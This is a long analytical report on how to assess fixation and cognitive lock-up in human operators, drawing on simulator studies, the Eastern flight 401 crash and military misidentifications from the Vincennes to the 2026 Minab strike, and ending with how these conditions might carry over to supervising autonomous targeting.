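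### Why the two trials differ

Chance and the time limit could explain the whole difference, but the false leads also differed in strength. Meyer's participants heard a named diagnosis from a doctor who knew the patient, while Ferreira's participants read a medical history that only suggested one. The suggestion of asthma also added little to what participants would have thought anyway. Nine of the 17 with the misleading handover named a tightening of the airways, as in asthma, as their leading diagnosis, but so did eight of the 17 with the neutral handover. The examiners thought that participants fixated on a single diagnosis regardless of what they had read.

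Almost everyone recognised the heart attack if nobody misled them, so a false lead could do a lot of harm. The mucus plug was hard even without a false lead, and only 13 of the 34 participants removed the blocked tube, so a false lead had less room to do harm. *The response of anesthesia trainees to simulated critical incidents* (1989) had already found that some simulated problems were harder than others and that individuals varied widely in handling them. To test the effect of a false lead, researchers need a problem that most people can solve without one, but that is hard enough for a false lead to stop some of them.

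The patients also behaved differently. The Basel patient's condition did not force participants to reconsider, whereas in Pietermaritzburg the patient's oxygen kept falling while treatments for asthma failed, which gave even misled participants reason to doubt the handover. If the model is right that acting produces the cues that lead people to revise a diagnosis, these signs would reduce the effect of a false lead.

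The two trials differed in all these ways, so they cannot show which difference mattered most. A better test would put larger groups through the same emergency, giving each group either a neutral handover, a suggestive history or another doctor's explicit diagnosis, and run long enough for most people to finish. Until someone does this, an assessor should treat an explicit diagnosis from a trusted source as a serious risk and a suggestive history as a possible one.

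### Why nobody knows how often anaesthetists fixate

Rates of fixation differ widely between simulator studies. In *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (1992), 30 anaesthetists, from residents to experienced private practitioners, handled several emergencies on a computer screen, and 63 per cent made at least one fixation error. Rudolph classed 28 per cent of her residents as fixated. Part of the difference presumably comes from how fixation was counted, because a person is more likely to make at least one fixation error over several emergencies than to be fixated throughout a single one.

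Bias counts can be higher still, even among people who do well. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017) reviewed 70 simulator sessions with 25 newly qualified doctors in South Australia. Two assessors saw anchoring in 76 per cent of the sessions and premature closure in 79 per cent, yet the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 85 per cent. Anchoring was associated with slower diagnosis, but the doctors must still have reached the correct diagnosis in most of the sessions where it occurred.

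This was a pilot study, and its percentages depend heavily on the judgement of the assessors, who knew the correct diagnosis while they watched. The assessors agreed well on most of the biases but hardly at all on overconfidence. The same few doctors appeared in several sessions each, so the 70 sessions give less information than sessions with 70 different doctors would.

As with the nuclear tests, these percentages are not estimates of error rates in real work, because researchers choose emergencies hard enough to reveal errors.

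Reports from real hospitals avoid that problem but have others. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) analysed consecutive reports that staff had sent voluntarily to a German database. It found errors of situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, in 81.5 per cent of the reports. Somebody had failed to perceive information in 38 per cent of the reports, failed to understand it in 31.5 per cent, and misjudged what would happen next in 12 per cent.

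Those are shares of the reported incidents, and nobody knows how many operations went well or how many incidents went unreported. The two experts agreed only moderately on which kind of error had occurred. When one error led to another, they counted only the most basic one, so a failure to revise might not be counted if it followed from a failure to notice something.

Schulz and colleagues did not count fixation, and one of their cases shows how it can be classed as something else. A nurse told an anaesthetist that a syringe of remifentanil, a strong painkiller, was ready. He connected it, and over the next few minutes the patient's heart rate and blood pressure rose. He tried to deepen the anaesthetic, without success. The nurse then returned and asked whether he had added the drug, which revealed that the syringe had contained only salt water. Schulz and colleagues class this as relying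 too much on what is usually true. It might also have been a short fixation, but the report does not give the times and observations needed to decide. The case reached the database because somebody discovered the mistake, but an anaesthetist who never revises a wrong diagnosis may not know there is anything to report.

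## Checking whether operators leave one fault for another

Rudolph's residents had only one problem to solve. An operator handling two faults can judge the first one correctly and still fail by staying with it too long. This failure is called cognitive lock-up. A test for it needs a second fault and a record of when the operator turns to that fault.

### What happened on flight 401

The crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 had not misdiagnosed the fault they were working on when the aircraft crashed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the flight's last minutes in its *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973). The aircraft was approaching Miami on the night of 29 December 1972, with 176 people on board, when the green light that shows the nose wheel is down and locked failed to come on.

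The crew climbed to 2,000 feet to deal with the problem, and at 23:36 the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer took out the light's lens assembly, which jammed when he tried to put it back. The captain helped him and sent the second officer below the flight deck to check the nose gear through an optical sight. These were sensible ways to find out whether the wheel or the light was at fault. Both bulbs in the light had burned out.

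Meanwhile, the autopilot had stopped holding the altitude. The NTSB thought the captain might have accidentally pushed the control wheel when he turned to speak to the second officer, which would have left the autopilot holding the angle of the nose instead. Later, 160 seconds before the crash, the engine power began to fall and the aircraft began to sink. The NTSB believed that one or both pilots had pulled back the throttles on purpose, probably to correct the speed.

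The crew had already corrected one small loss of altitude. The aircraft dropped 100 feet at 23:37:24, and about 30 seconds passed before anyone responded. By then the controller had asked for a new heading, which the first officer had to set on the autopilot panel. The request may have brought his attention back to the instruments.

Nothing similar happened during the final descent. At 23:40:38 a half-second chord sounded, meaning that the aircraft was 250 feet from its selected altitude. Nobody mentioned it or corrected the height, and the NTSB concluded that the crew had not heard it. A minute later the controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on his radar display and asked how things were "comin' along". He knew that the display sometimes showed a wrong altitude for a few sweeps, and he had five other flights to handle. His question did not mention altitude, so it was hardly a warning. The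 crew replied that they wanted to turn back. At 23:42:05 the first officer noticed that something had happened to the altitude, and seven seconds later the aircraft hit the ground. The crash killed 101 people, including two who died more than a week later.

The crew did have one false belief. The first officer asked at the end whether they were still at 2,000 feet, which suggests that he had assumed so until then. The crew had this belief because they had stopped looking at the altimeters, not because they had misread them.

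The crew could have left the light alone for a while. The aircraft had taken off with 85,000 pounds of fuel and was expected to burn 42,000 on the way, so about half should have remained. Four people were in the cockpit, including an airline maintenance specialist, and the NTSB faulted the captain for not making sure that one pilot was monitoring the flight. If one pilot had been assigned to do that, nobody would have had to switch between the two problems.

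### Seeing a second fault and leaving it

The crew of flight 401 noticed the descent too late, so the accident cannot show how people respond to a second fault they know about. In 1989 Moray and Rotenberg studied people controlling a simulated heating and flow system, and recorded their eye movements and control actions. The usual definition of lock-up comes from this work.

An evaluator needs both kinds of record because a better alarm might help an operator who never looks at the second fault. If she looks at it and goes back to the first, another alarm would probably add little, since she already has the information.

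In the doctoral thesis *Sticking to plans*, Meij (2004) tested this with fires on a simulated ship. Participants detected second fires but did not turn to them, so a failure to notice could not explain the lock-up. More complex diagnoses did not make the lock-up worse, which is evidence against the idea that people lack the mental capacity to switch. Participants switched more readily when the benefits of switching clearly outweighed the disadvantages, but some lock-up remained.

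People supervising a whole system may also stop monitoring parts of it. Kerstholt, Passenier and colleagues (1996), in *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making*, had participants supervise four independent subsystems of a ship. To correct a deviation, participants first had to request more information and find the cause. While doing this, they generally neglected to monitor the other subsystems. Perhaps a subsystem drifting out of range is easier to miss than a fire on a screen.

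The participants could also stabilise an additional fault to gain more time to diagnose it, but they tended not to interrupt the diagnosis they had begun. This is better evidence of harmful lock-up than an unfinished second repair would be, because an operator can stabilise a fault without solving it. The heart-surgery team did this when it raised the patient's blood pressure before finding out why it had fallen.

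### How false alarms add to the delay

In *Fault management in supervisory control* (2000), Kerstholt and Passenier gave 39 students on maritime courses several disturbances to diagnose, some of which were false alarms. The false alarms changed how often the students checked the subsystems and made them take longer to solve problems. The students also tended to handle disturbances one after another, which was one reason they did badly when faults spread.

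Longer diagnoses do more harm when operators handle faults one at a time, because each one delays every fault still waiting. If three faults appear together and each takes one minute to diagnose, the third waits two minutes. If false alarms add 20 seconds to each diagnosis, the third waits two minutes and 40 seconds, even if the operator is no more reluctant to switch than before.

### When the first task is nearly finished

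In *The effect of time pressure and task completion on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* (2011), Schreuder and Mioch used a version of Meij's fire-fighting task to test two possible causes of lock-up. Their 46 participants, mostly students and research staff, asked up to four questions about each fire to find the right way to put it out. An urgent fire broke out after they had asked either one or three questions about a normal fire, and they had either plenty of time for the normal fire or barely enough.

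Participants gained one point for putting out a normal fire and lost one if they failed. For an urgent fire, they gained or lost three. The researchers set the times so that anyone who finished putting out the normal fire first would be too late to put out the urgent one.

Participants finished the normal fire first in 43 per cent of the scenarios in which they had asked three questions, compared with 11 per cent when they had asked one. After three questions, they also took longer to turn to the urgent fire, averaging 5.9 seconds compared with 4.1 after one. Time pressure had no measurable effect on either result.

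Some participants may have been taking a sensible gamble, because they did not know how long the urgent fire would last. Take someone who has nearly finished a normal fire and has little time left for it. If she switches, she loses the normal fire and saves the urgent one, for two points. If she stays, she gets four points if the urgent fire lasts long enough and loses two if it does not. With *p* as the chance that it lasts,

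expected points from staying = 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 2.

This is more than two only if *p* is above two-thirds, so someone confident that it is might reasonably stay. But participants with plenty of time had nothing to gain by staying, because they could deal with both fires by switching and coming back. They stayed about as often as the others, so a calculated gamble probably doesn't explain the whole result.

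Schreuder and Mioch conclude that people are biased towards completing a task that is almost done. Their experiment does not separate this bias from a more sensible preference for finishing when the delay would be short. A participant who had asked three questions had only one left, so finishing would delay the response to the urgent fire less than it would for someone with two or three still to ask. To isolate the bias, researchers would have to keep the remaining work the same and vary only how much the person had already done.

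The lack of an effect from time pressure is a problem for the computer model by Mioch and colleagues, in which switching becomes harder once tasks need more than 75 per cent of the available time. The normal fire needed at least 88 per cent in one condition and at most 40 per cent in the other, so by the model, switching should have been harder in the first. However, all the deadlines were fixed, and Schreuder and Mioch point out that people might respond differently when a situation worsens at a changing speed, as it often does in a real plant.

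The participants met each test condition twice. They finished the wrong fire first in 34 per cent of the scenarios the first time and 21 per cent the second, presumably because by then they had seen urgent fires burn down. Schreuder and Mioch suggest that their results apply to any field and to people in general. That is a broad conclusion to draw from volunteers with about 15 minutes of training, especially when one repetition changed their behaviour so much.

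The wish to finish a nearly completed task also matters in aviation, where the last task of a flight is the landing. Singh (2025) reviewed lock-up among airline pilots and its part in unstable approaches, in which the aircraft is not properly set up for landing. Pilots could have prevented many of the resulting accidents by abandoning the approach and going around. The possible causes Singh examines include the wish to complete the task and the perceived downsides of switching. A pilot who continues an unstable approach may have no second fault to attend to, so the error is often closer to fixation on a course of action than to lock-up. Dehais and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants decided whether to land or go around, with a penalty for going around. They took more risks to land when money was at stake.

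### Differences between operators

Kerstholt and colleagues found that people differed widely in how they approached the ship task and how well they reasoned. Jipp (2016), in *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, looked for abilities that might explain such differences. Eighty-five people monitored automated aircraft functions and took standard tests of sustained attention and working memory, the ability to hold and update information. They reacted more slowly to a failure that followed another than to the first one. People with better scores were a little faster at the first failure, and their advantage was larger at the next.

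According to *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the participants were students and the displays resembled those of an Airbus A320. The autopilot failed first, then an engine. If the order was always the same, part of the delay in reacting to the engine failure may have come from the type of failure. Anyone busy with one failure will probably also be somewhat slower to react to another, so a slow second reaction does not prove that the person stayed too long with the first.

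Jipp recommends that employers consider these abilities when selecting operators. The results support further research, but they don't establish a pass mark, and none of the participants was a working operator. A candidate with an excellent memory could still have a habit of finishing whatever she starts. Watching her handle two faults would be safer than relying on her test score.

### When finishing first is sensible

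SKYbrary's *Cognitive Lockup* (2024), an article in an online aviation safety reference, points out that changing tasks takes time, so it is usually most efficient to finish one before starting another. An operator who returns to a task has to remember where she was and check what has changed. Some tasks are also dangerous to leave half done. An operator who has opened a drain, for example, should normally close it before she walks away.

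Operators can switch tasks often and still perform poorly. Schreuder and Mioch cite a study by Grootjen, Neerincx and Veltman in which participants handled emergencies on a ship. When overloaded, participants switched between tasks much more than the best strategy required, rather than locking up. Like Rudolph's vagabonding residents, they might have done better to stay with each problem longer.

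An evaluator therefore has to estimate when the operator should have switched and compare that with when she did. At any moment,

cost of staying = second fault's damage per minute × minutes the first fault still needs

cost of switching = first fault's damage per minute × minutes she would be away from it.

Serial handling becomes harmful when the cost of staying passes the cost of switching.

In the earlier example, an operator is freeing a stuck valve while a feed tank fills. The valve does 8 units of damage a minute until she frees it. The tank does none at first, but its rate of damage rises steadily, to 1 unit a minute after one minute, 2 after two minutes and so on. Closing the tank's inlet takes a minute, and turning to the tank and back takes half a minute each way. Switching would keep her away from the valve for two minutes and so add 16 units of valve damage.

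| Minutes since the tank began to fill | Tank's damage per minute | Cost of staying if the valve needed 12 minutes at the start | Cost of staying if the valve needed 4 minutes at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 3 |

If the valve needed 12 minutes, the damage from staying would pass 16 after about a minute and a half. An operator who turns to the tank at two minutes is half a minute late, perhaps only the time she took to notice and decide. Together, the two faults then do about 118 units of damage. The total is about 140 if she waits until six minutes, and about 187 if she frees the valve first.

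If the valve needed only four minutes, the loss from staying would never get near 16, and she should finish. Her total loss would then be about 47 units, compared with 49 if she left the valve at once. In both cases an observer would see an operator who keeps working on a valve while a tank fills, but only the first case would be harmful lock-up.

The formula assumes that the tank's rate of damage stays constant, because the operator may not know how fast it will rise. An operator who did know would leave the 12-minute job immediately and keep the total to about 113. An evaluator who wants to hold operators to that higher standard should first check that their training or displays let them predict the rise.

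For flight 401, the comparison is easy even without figures. A glance at the altimeter would have interrupted work on the light for a second or two, while the descent threatened everyone on board. The altitude chord, if nothing earlier, gave the crew a cue with 94 seconds left before impact.

### Setting up the test

Most pairs of faults are harder to compare. Before the test, the evaluator can ask experienced operators to estimate the damage each fault would do and how long each repair would take. They will probably give ranges, from which the evaluator can work out the earliest and latest reasonable moments to switch. Only operators who switch after the latest moment should count as late.

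For each run, the evaluator should record when the second fault became visible, when the operator first looked at it or mentioned it, and when she first acted on it. A quick step to stabilise the second fault should count as a successful response, even if she then returns to the first. If she says she has seen the second fault but will finish dealing with the first, the evaluator can ask her afterwards how long she thought the second could wait. A wrong estimate would point to a gap in her knowledge of the system. If she estimated correctly and still left the fault for longer than that, it would be stronger evidence of lock-up.

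The second fault should arrive at different stages of the operator's work on the first, including shortly before the end, when Schreuder and Mioch found the most lock-up. In some runs the right choice should be to finish dealing with the first fault, so that operators cannot pass by switching to every new alarm. A few false alarms would make the choice more realistic.

Because people differ so much, it is better to test the same operators under each condition than to compare separate groups. Pennanen and Oksama (2026), in *Pressure in the spotlight*, did this with 30 people who prioritised between tasks under different kinds of pressure. The faults should change between runs, though, or an operator may switch promptly only because she remembers what happened last time.

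## Examining military misidentifications for fixation

The three tests used for Three Mile Island (a reasonable first assessment, persistence in it and an opportunity to revise it) also apply to military misidentifications. Hindsight is a problem here too, and there is less evidence to judge by because firing ends the crew's chance to revise its assessment. A ship's crew may fire after a few minutes, whereas the Three Mile Island crew had hours to notice their mistake.

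### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down with some 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, reported in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He could compare what the crew said they had seen with the radar data, because the ship's computers had recorded it second by second.

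An operator first labelled the aircraft unknown and assumed hostile. At about 06:50 GMT the identification supervisor reported a possible F-14, a fighter that Iran flew. His equipment, which queried aircraft by radio, had briefly displayed a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it took off, but his equipment kept querying the airfield as the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal from the airfield to the ship.

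The first assessment was reasonable. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend, and the aircraft was flying towards the ship without answering its warnings.

| Time (GMT) | Contrary cue | Who could see or hear it | What happened to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | The airline schedule lists flight 655, due to leave at 06:20 | The identification supervisor, who looked at the schedule | It stayed hostile (the flight was 27 minutes late) |
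| 06:50 | A second radio check gets only the type of reply that civil aircraft give, though military aircraft can give it too | The tactical information coordinator, who reported on aircraft over the ship's internal circuit | He remained convinced that it was an F-14 |
| 06:51 | An officer sees the aircraft climbing slowly and calls out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight | The captain and his air-warfare officer | The captain raised a hand to acknowledge the call, but the label stayed |
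| 06:51–06:52 | The ship's own radio warnings give the aircraft's altitude as 7,000, then 9,000, then 10,000 feet | The operators who sent the warnings | Those on the military frequency still addressed a fighter |
| 06:52 | The ship has detected no radar signals from a fighter | The captain | He held fire, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off |
| 06:53 | The aircraft is at 11,230 feet, 16 nautical miles away and climbing | The coordinator and the air-warfare officer, on their own displays | The coordinator soon began to report a descent |

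The aircraft did not descend before the missiles hit it. It climbed about 3,700 feet as it flew from 22 to 10 miles from the ship, the period in which several crew members remembered it descending.

The crew of the Vincennes had labelled the aircraft an F-14 for about four minutes when they fired, and they kept the label afterwards. At 07:19 they reported that they had shot down an F-14. By 14:45 the regional commander had reported that an Iranian airliner was overdue at Dubai, yet at 16:30 the crew still described an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one operator's memory of that altitude to a reading taken 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the wreck was falling.

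### Who on the ship was fixated

The coordinator is the clearest case of fixation. When he checked the code himself, he did not get the military reply again, and he reported a descent while his display showed a climb. According to testimony, he was shouting by the end.

The air-warfare officer passed the reports on to the captain, although the console in front of the officer showed the altitude. He testified that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had found reliable. His testimony is good evidence of a missed opportunity, but the computers kept no record of his actions at the console, so nobody can confirm whether he looked at the altitude.

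The evidence that Captain Rogers was fixated is much weaker. He had known of the aircraft for less than four minutes when he decided to fire, and he was directing a gun battle. His own display was set to the boats, and the large shared screens could not show changes in altitude. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar, which suggests he was still open to contrary evidence. The altitudes he heard were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, and the false ones began only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision. The boats were a real threat and he had assigned an experienced officer to watch the air, so his attention to the boats is weak evidence of cognitive lock-up.

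The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the final report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, arguing that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been unidentified and assumed hostile, and that a climbing aircraft could also attack. If Crowe was right, freeing the crew from their fixation might not have saved the airliner.

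Fogarty's findings are also evidence against blaming the crew's trust in a machine. The Aegis combat system tracked the flight accurately, and Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone.

### Why they reported a descent

After the hearings closed, a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist tried to explain why the testimony differed from the recording. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a scenario unconsciously distorts information until it fits. This goes further than ordinary fixation, since the coordinator would have had to misperceive contrary evidence as support for his belief. Fogarty adopted the idea cautiously, writing that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". He also allowed a simpler explanation. The aircraft's range was falling as it approached, and the coordinator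 might have read out ranges that others took for altitudes, or mixed up the two on his display.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another explanation. The computer changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and gave the old number to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. Fogarty's timeline gives this some support. At 06:52 an operator briefly selected track 4474, which was then 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, while the airliner was flying at about 360. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing a number on the data link at that time, but someone could have used an out-of-date number.

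The mix-up could explain why the captain was given a wrong answer. It explains the coordinator's repeated reports less well, because he remembered the number changing. To the extent that the mix-up caused these errors, the remedy is a better way of numbering tracks, and training the crew to keep an open mind would have helped little.

The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, correctly saw that the same aircraft was climbing, and some of them took it for a routine passenger flight. Their captain judged it harmless. According to the Navy's history, he did not pass this on because he assumed the Vincennes had the better picture. The Vincennes crew therefore never heard an assessment that might have broken their fixation.

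### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The crew of the Vincennes applied the F-14 label themselves, but a computer mislabelled a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, an American Patriot missile battery tracked the jet as it began its descent. The Patriot's computer displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol appeared to be coming straight at the Patriot crew. They questioned the aircraft by radio, got no reply and fired, killing both men on board.

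The crew had about a minute to decide. The three-minute figure on The Cove, an Australian Army website, covers the time from the computer's classification to the destruction of the aircraft.

The Patriot crew reasonably took the symbol seriously, and there is little sign that they held to it against contrary evidence. The jet's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew, so its failure to respond seemed to support the label. The Patriot crew also lacked a wider view of the air traffic, which might have helped them recognise the jet. They had no direct data link to their headquarters because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

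The crew accepted a machine's label rather than fixating. They did check it and got no radio reply, but the computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its grounds for classifying a target as hostile, so their check repeated the same evidence. An independent check would have needed another source, such as a unit that had followed the jet from Iraq.

The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. They fired before they had that chance to revise. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. The computer's criteria were also very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to use. Waiting was also risky, because a real missile could have hit the battery.

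The American inquiry put more weight on the failed equipment in the jet. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also found that the crew had followed the rules, but concluded that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. The three groups could have been working from shared data, so these were not necessarily separate failures. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers broke launch procedures and that the official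 summary did not explain the misidentification. The case cannot be called a fixation without knowing why the operators misidentified the jet or when any contrary cues appeared.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

Lack of time explains the Kabul strike much less well. American forces watched a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours, then destroyed it with a missile from a drone. They believed it was carrying explosives for an attack on the airport, where a bomb had killed more than 180 people three days earlier. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other people, seven of them children.

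Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike. His team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to *DoD Says Botched Afghanistan Airstrike in Final Days of War* (2021). He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of law.

The first label rested on intelligence about a white Corolla. This was a reason to watch such a car, but weak evidence that any particular one held a bomb, because Corollas are common in Afghanistan (The Intercept, 2021). Ahmadi then did ordinary things that seemed to strengthen the case. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he stopped at a suspected Islamic State location and the team saw someone hand over a computer bag, which they noticed because the airport bomber had used one. He also carried water containers that they mistook for explosives, according to Common Dreams,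 citing a New York Times analysis of a redacted military report.

An invented example shows how hours of watching can make such an error worse. Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 against a car being the bomber's. The driver then does seven ordinary things, each as likely from an innocent man as from an attacker, so the odds should not change. But if an analyst treats each one as twice as likely from an attacker, the odds that the car is the bomber's double seven times, and it now seems more likely than not to be his (128 to 100).

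The head of Central Command had denied that the strike was rushed. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, Said concluded that eight hours was too short for the careful analysis that might have caught the mistake. The two views are compatible if the team had plenty of time to watch the car but not enough to investigate its driver. The team was also following several other vehicles and threats.

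The belief persisted after the strike. The Pentagon at first said that the missile had set off further explosions, which suggested that the car was full of bombs, but investigators later found no sign of explosives in it.

The team clearly persisted, and Said's finding of confirmation bias is direct evidence that they misread what they saw. It is harder to judge whether they missed a clear opportunity to revise their view. Said did not disclose the intelligence that had drawn attention to Ahmadi, so an outsider cannot tell how strong the case looked at the start or which observations should have led the team to abandon it. The evidence therefore supports only a probable fixation.

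### The USS Gettysburg

Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s from the carrier it was escorting. Its crew believed the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed.

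The Navy's 152-page investigation, published a year later, found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as Task & Purpose reports, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of errors after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

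A finding that a decision was unreasonable does not show that fixation caused it. The captain may have misjudged the jets from the start, and crews with poor training or broken equipment may have lacked the cues they needed. To choose between these explanations, investigators need to know the order in which the cues reached him. On the Vincennes, investigators found signs of fixation and still called its captain's decision prudent, so the verdict on a commander is a poor guide to what his crew believed.

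### The school at Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. American planners had used an AI system during targeting, but official findings establish little about its part in the error. The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) still described the role of AI as unresolved on 23 October.

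Unnamed officials are the source of what is known about the inquiry. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), they describe old intelligence, hurried planning, cuts to civilian protection staff and too much reliance on AI. Several other outlets repeat a Bloomberg report based on interviews with unnamed officials, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

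By this account, the label came from an intelligence database that listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. The land had once been part of a military compound, so the label was presumably correct at first. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that walls separated the school from the compound by around 2017, and that images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. An analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the targeting database.

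That would be an organisation's failure to update a record rather than a fixation, because the people who chose the target may never have seen the analyst's note.

The officials also said that some staff had expected the AI system, Palantir's Maven, to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, the lack of a warning may have reassured them, much as the lack of radiation signs reassured the Halden crews. Palantir says it was not responsible for finding faults in the intelligence and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. According to an unnamed source in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the company has since added tools that look for such faults. The same article reports that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes and that no civilian protection team reviewed the site.

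### The cases compared

None of these cases is evidence about fully autonomous weapons. People decided to fire in the first five, and no one has published a finding that a machine chose and attacked the school by itself. In the British report, "autonomous" means only that the Patriot battery was operating without a direct link to its headquarters.

| Case | First label and its source | Contrary evidence and who could see it | Verdict | Part played by automation |
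|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Assumed hostile, then F-14, from operators who misattributed a radio code | A steady climb, on the displays of the coordinator and the air-warfare officer | Fixation by the coordinator and probably the air-warfare officer, with a weak case against the captain | The computers tracked the airliner correctly, and people misidentified it |
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile, from the Patriot's computer | A wider view of the air traffic, which the crew did not have | Acceptance of a machine's label | A machine classified the jet, and the crew fired |
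| F/A-18, 2003 | Iraqi missile, from two Patriot batteries and a command centre | Not known | Undecided | Patriot operators were involved, but the reason for the label is not known |
| Kabul, 2021 | Suspected car bomb, from intelligence and surveillance | Ordinary behaviour, which the surveillance team misread | Probable fixation | The drone was remotely operated, and people identified the target |
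| Gettysburg, 2024 | Cruise missiles, from the ship's crew | Order and timing not established here | Undecided | Equipment failures contributed, and the captain decided to fire |
| Minab, 2026 | Military site, reportedly from an old database entry | Satellite images and an analyst's note, reportedly kept outside the targeting database | Apparently an outdated record, with possible over-reliance on AI | AI supported the targeting, but its part in the error is unresolved |

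## Judging which conditions carry over to autonomous targeting

None of the tests or incidents described so far involved people known to be supervising weapons that chose their own targets. An assessor therefore has to extrapolate from other kinds of work, and can do so more confidently for some conditions than for others. In the table, a condition "carries over" if the same mechanism would mislead a supervisor of autonomous targeting. It carries over "in altered form" if it would arise or do harm in a different way.

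| Condition | Mechanism in civil work | Counterpart in autonomous targeting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong first cue | An early symptom or a colleague's diagnosis points to the wrong fault | The machine labels an object as a target | Carries over in altered form, though its effect over time is unknown |
| Masking | A second fault or an automatic controller hides a symptom | Software merges sensors that disagree, or gives one object's history to another | Carries over in altered form (inference) |
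| Displays of commanded state | A light shows the command sent to a valve | A screen shows an attack as aborted when the weapon has not obeyed | Carries over (inference) |
| Several simultaneous problems | The operator stays with one fault while another grows | The supervisor studies one engagement while others proceed | Carries over (inference), with more harm if attacks need no approval |
| Time available | Cues accumulate over minutes or hours | The supervisor has anything from hours to seconds | Carries over if there are minutes to spare, but not if there are only seconds |

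Only the verdict on the first cue has experiments on target identification behind it.

### The machine's label

A control room operator usually forms her first assessment from readings that she can look at again. A supervisor of autonomous targeting may instead get hers from the software, as a box on a screen marked "missile launcher". If she doesn't know which features led the software to that label, she can't know which finding should make her abandon it. The heart specialist who recovered from his first guess knew which finding counted against it, because he understood what a missing click meant.

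A supervisor may also misjudge how strong the cue is. Suppose the software labels 95 per cent of launchers and 95 per cent of ordinary lorries correctly, and one vehicle in 50 is a launcher. Among 1,000 vehicles, it will mark 19 of the 20 launchers and 49 of the 980 lorries as launchers. Only 19 of the 68 marked vehicles, or 28 per cent, are launchers. A supervisor who takes "95 per cent accurate" to mean a 95 per cent chance that a marked vehicle is a launcher starts out far too confident.

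Horowitz and Kahn (2023; final version 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice on a target. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The researchers then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, and told them it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

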